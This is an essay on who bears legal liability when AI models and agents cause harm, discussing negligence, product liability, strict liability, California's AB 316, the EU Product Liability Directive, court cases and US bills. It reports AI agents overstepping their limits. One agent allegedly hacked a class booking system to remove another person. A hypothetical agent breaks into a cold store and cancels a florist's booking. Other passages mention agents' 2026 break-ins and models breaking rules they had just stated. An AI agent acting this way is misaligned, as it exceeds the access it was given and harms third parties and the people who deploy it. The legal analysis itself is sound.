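Ayres and Balkin's main example is defamation. A user asks a language model to list a person's crimes, and the model invents some. If the victim is a public figure, American law normally requires proof that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. A language model doesn't know anything in the required sense, so under this rule nobody might be liable. Ayres and Balkin would treat the model as a product with a defective design. Its developers would have to choose training text carefully, filter harmful output, test the model, keep it up to date and warn users. A user would count as malicious if they worded a prompt to get damaging claims about a public figure, whether or not the claims were true, and then published them.

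American courts consider a speaker's state of mind partly because people who fear a lawsuit may stop saying true and useful things. Ayres and Balkin reply that a program has no freedom to protect and can't be frightened into silence. But its developer does have that freedom and can be frightened, and might respond to the threat of lawsuits by making the model refuse to discuss public figures at all. Ayres and Balkin answer that the law doesn't excuse a malicious speaker just because other people want to listen. But their standard would also apply to developers who were only careless, so the loss to readers deserves more weight than they give it.

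They are more convincing about companies that replace staff with software. A company should not owe people less care because it used an AI agent instead of a person. For instance, if a financial adviser owes clients the highest standard of care, a company that replaces the adviser with a program should owe them the same. This would prevent a company from reducing its liability by using an AI agent, which can't be blamed, in place of a clerk who could be.

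### One harm under four rules

A man in Australia asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Little was at stake, but a similar shortcut in another setting could cost people a lot of money.

Suppose a caterer's employee asks an AI agent to book space in a cold store that is full. The agent breaks into the store's booking system and cancels a florist's reservation. The cooling in the florist's room switches off automatically, and flowers worth $100,000 die. The florist could seek compensation under four legal rules, whose details vary from place to place.

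| Rule | What the florist has to prove | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Somebody who owed the florist reasonable care failed to take it, and this caused a foreseeable loss | Whoever was careless, which could be the developer, the caterer or both |
| Product liability | The agent is a product with a defect, and the defect caused the loss | Usually the developer |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The activity is dangerous enough for the rule to apply, and it caused the loss | Whoever carried on the activity, most likely the developer |
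| An employer's liability for staff | The agent did something that would have been a wrong if an employee had done it at work | The caterer |

Under negligence, the main dispute would be about which precautions were reasonable. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand suggested that leaving out a precaution is careless if it would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose the caterer could have made the agent ask for approval before entering another company's systems, at a cost of $600 a year in staff time. If this would have removed a 1% yearly chance of losing the flowers, it was worth 0.01 × $100,000 = $1,000 a year, so the caterer was careless. If approval had cost $2,000 a year, leaving it out would have been reasonable, and the florist would have to bear the loss unless somebody else was at fault.

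The florist probably can't find out most of these numbers. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter liability, argues that victims can't prove a fault in design or training when a few companies control the evidence. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that courts don't always need that evidence. If a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer that something was wrong without examining the software. An agent that breaks into a stranger's booking system looks similar, but the court would still have to decide whether the developer or the caterer was at fault.

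Product liability focuses on the thing sold. To prove a design defect, the florist would usually have to show that a safer design was available at a reasonable cost. Internal records could help show this. For example, Anthropic chose between two versions of Claude Mythos 5, so a court could compare them, but it would have to weigh the added risk of the chosen version against its greater usability. The case might not reach that comparison, because American courts are unsure whether an AI model is a product at all, as the Future of Life Institute points out.

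Under strict liability, someone can be liable for harm without having been careless. It applies to activities such as blasting with explosives, and one of its origins is the case of the English reservoir that flooded a neighbour's mine. If it applied here, the developer would pay for the flowers even if the only effective precaution had cost $2,000 a year. The developer still wouldn't take that precaution, because paying for dead flowers would cost $1,000 a year on average. In this example, strict liability changes who bears the loss but not how careful anyone is. It could make developers more careful in other cases, because they would have to pay even if the victim never discovered which precaution they had skipped. It also gives them a reason to consider whether a system is worth releasing at all.

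The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Calo thinks negligence liability can still push companies to test their systems better, as it has done in computer security.

Even strict liability deters a company only weakly when it could cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion releases a system with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is $1 billion. It would have a financial reason to spend only up to $1 billion on preventing the disaster, although spending up to $10 billion would be worthwhile for society. Compulsory insurance could reduce this gap, but only up to the amount insurers will cover.

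The last rule makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and supervised them carefully. If the caterer's employee had hacked the cold store to get the space, the florist could have tried to make the caterer pay. Courts would have to extend the rule to cover an AI agent, because a program is not an employee. Ayres and Balkin favour something close to this, and it would address much of Weil's concern. The disadvantage is that the company that pays had no part in training the model. The caterer might try to recover the money from the developer, but the Future of Life Institute complains that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller businesses, which can do little to test or repair a model.

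### What anyone could have foreseen

Negligence covers only the kinds of harm that people could reasonably have foreseen, and developers can't predict everything a trained model will do. Many legal scholars have concluded that existing law is inadequate for AI. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, calls this attitude "technological exceptionalism" and points out that human decisions are imperfect too. Employers can't predict everything their staff will do either, and courts have long dealt with accidents at work.

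Liability depends heavily on how precisely a defendant must be able to foresee the harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him severely. The House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because it was foreseeable that a lamp might burn a child, even though nobody could have foreseen the explosion.

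By the same reasoning, a developer need only have foreseen that an agent with a difficult task might break into somebody's system and damage their property, not that it would cancel a florist's booking. Such a break-in is hard to call far-fetched after those of 2026. The caterer may have a better excuse, especially if the developer advertised the agent as safe for office work.

Defendants can also argue that an agent's decision was a separate cause that came between their carelessness and the harm. If a shopkeeper forgets to lock a door and a burglar steals a customer's coat, a court may attribute the loss to the burglar. An agent that hacks a booking system is a little like the burglar, but the agent can't be sued, and the defendants built it or gave it a task.

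### Giving agents legal duties

O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents should have legal duties of their own, without becoming legal persons or gaining rights. Developers would have to design agents to obey important laws and to refuse orders to break them. They are particularly concerned about "AI henchmen", agents with no conscience or fear of prison that would carry out any order. The danger is greatest in government, where an official might give them unlawful orders that human staff would have refused.

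This proposal could also help the florist. An employer is normally liable for what an employee does only if the employee committed a legal wrong. If the agent had a legal duty not to enter other people's computers, the caterer could be liable when the agent breached it. Courts would still need an objective version of any duty that depends on intent, and people would still have to pay the compensation.

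A duty prevents harm only if it affects what the agent does, and some models have broken rules they had just stated correctly. A regulator would therefore need evidence from testing before relying on a developer's promise that its agent follows the law.

### California removes one excuse

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed a plaintiff from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots as well as agents, because the bill defines AI as systems with varying levels of autonomy that infer from their input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual surroundings.

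TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), which analyzes the version considered in June, reports their concern that courts might refuse to hear any evidence about an AI system, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The final text expressly allows all three kinds of evidence, which seems to meet their objection almost point by point.

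In the florist's case, the developer could no longer argue that the agent did it by itself. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the break-in, that a fault in the cold store's software had killed the flowers, or that the caterer had carelessly given the agent too much access. If a court found that everyone had taken reasonable care, the florist would get nothing in a negligence case.

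The law therefore doesn't close the responsibility gap that Matthias described, although it stops companies from exploiting one version of it by blaming an autonomous AI. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy supported the bill but told the committee that it would not make a victim's case easier to prove. The committee knew of no defendant who had won by blaming an autonomous AI, so the law mainly prevents a defence that might have become popular later.

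### Europe treats software as a product

The European Union has gone further by changing what victims have to prove. Its new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law.

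The directive also lets a court order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the victim has a plausible case. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can then try to prove otherwise.

Some provisions suit AI particularly well. Judges deciding whether a product was defective must consider its ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if it came from an update or another change under the manufacturer's control. But manufacturers are not liable if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed this defence. A developer whose model did something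 entirely new might use the defence, but later developers could not once reports of the case had been published.

The florist probably could not claim under the directive, because it excludes property used only for business. Someone who had stored flowers for their own wedding might be able to. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses.

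In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have helped victims in negligence cases. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so a European florist would have to rely mainly on national negligence law, where it is hardest to prove what happened inside a developer's company.

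### What the courts have decided

The best-known ruling on an autonomous program, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), involved a very small sum. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about fares to a grandmother's funeral. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, but the airline's policy required passengers to apply before travelling. The airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

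The small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's defence. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that a tribunal can hold an operator liable for a chatbot's false statement without deciding what the chatbot knew.

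The radio host Mark Walters was less successful against OpenAI. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and ChatGPT falsely said that it accused Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, because the journalist had not believed the claim and OpenAI had warned users about such mistakes. The court also found no evidence that the company had been negligent or had acted with the malice that a public figure has to prove. It examined OpenAI's conduct and state of mind instead of the model's, much as Ayres and Balkin recommend. Under an objective standard, victims have somebody to sue, but they can lose if the developer took reasonable care or if nobody believed the false statement.

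In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son took his own life. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claim proceed, treating the app as a product where the claim concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes the case as part of a trend toward treating AI systems as products. The ruling did not decide whether the company was liable. In late 2025, the lawyers' blog Drug & Device Law noted that no court had yet decided whether a chatbot's maker was liable in such a case. The parties in *Garcia* agreed to settle in January 2026.

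In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal 2019 crash in Key Largo. George McGee was driving a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The jury found that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to give adequate warnings. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

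The victims' losses came to $129 million, and Tesla's 33% share of the fault made it liable for about $42.6 million of that. The jury assigned the driver twice as much of the fault as Tesla. It then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. In the fatal Uber crash, by contrast, only the distracted safety driver was convicted of a crime. One reason for the difference is that a civil jury can divide fault and add punitive damages, whereas a criminal court has to decide whether each defendant committed an offence.

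Lawsuits against OpenAI test liability more directly. Axios counted a dozen alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress or a "dangerous public nuisance". Tech Policy Press reports that eight state attorneys general also sued the company in October 2026, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young people. More than a dozen attorneys general have separately asked OpenAI to preserve documents about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. None of these allegations or requests is a finding that OpenAI is liable.

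### The argument in Washington

The Trump administration wants AI companies to fear lawsuits, mostly under existing laws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. On 9 October, the administration's new AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but did not say what would happen if they didn't.

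Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, partly supported the administration's view at a Senate hearing on 30 September. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm praised the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, because it can adapt to new situations. Victims could sue under state law, and the Federal Trade Commission could use its power against unfair and deceptive business practices. But Ohm also said that having to prove intent could limit hacking laws, and he urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

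Members of Congress have proposed several changes.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Mainly developers | Careless design, poor warnings, broken promises about the product, and dangerous defects |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Developers and operators, in civil and criminal cases | Hacking by AI agents |
| Draft CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers | Harm by their agents, even if the developers took reasonable care |

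The *AI LEAD Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court. It defines a product's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer couldn't argue that surprising behavior was not part of the design. But in most design-defect claims, victims would still have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk. A court could infer a defect from the kind of accident, much as in Lior's example of the red light. Victims also wouldn't have to prove there was an alternative if the original design was "manifestly unreasonable", though the law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill doesn't define this term.

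Under the bill, operators would be liable in the developer's place mainly if they had substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. In the florist's case, the caterer had done neither, so if the developer was a defendant and could pay, the court would have to dismiss the caterer at the caterer's request. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the caterer could have to pay instead. The dismissal rule would protect small businesses from liability for mistakes made during training. The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to unreasonably limit their liability. But it would do little to encourage operators to supervise their agents, since careless supervision is neither modification nor deliberate misuse. Victims of careless supervision would have to rely on state law.

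The Hawley–Murphy bill would amend the existing hacking law in response to the agents' break-ins of 2026. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew or should have known that their agents could hack. Operators would be liable if they knew that an agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. The florist's case would probably depend on the developer's precautions, because the caterer did not know what the agent would do.

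A "should have known" standard largely removes the problem of proving intent. It is easy to defend in a civil case, where the developer only has to pay for the damage, but harder to defend in a criminal one. Ayres and Balkin argued for objective standards on the grounds that a program has no liberty to protect. A company's executives do, and Murphy has said that they could go to prison. A manager who failed to notice a risk they should have noticed deserves less punishment than one who noticed it and released the agent anyway.

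In *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, Wu (2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, released a draft in October that would make it easier for third parties such as the florist to sue developers. The draft goes further than a negligence rule because reasonable care would not be a defence. The Future of Life Institute's proposal for strict liability is narrower, since it would apply only when the most powerful systems cause catastrophic harm.

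Opponents of new liability rules worry about cost and competition with China. Most of the Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee emphasised the need to keep innovating. Kevin Frazier, a researcher at the University of Texas, has argued that differing rules in fifty states would burden small developers, and that standards for AI are too new for courts to apply. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responded that a proposed federal ban on state regulation could remove emerging forms of accountability and put nothing in their place. Frazier has a point about uncertainty, since a small company can't easily insure against an undefined standard. But courts develop such standards partly by deciding cases, so waiting for them to be settled first could take a long time.

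Bessent's remark also goes further than existing law. American courts will usually not make a developer pay for damage its agent did if the developer took reasonable care and the product has no defect. Making creators liable for whatever their systems do would require something like Trahan's draft.
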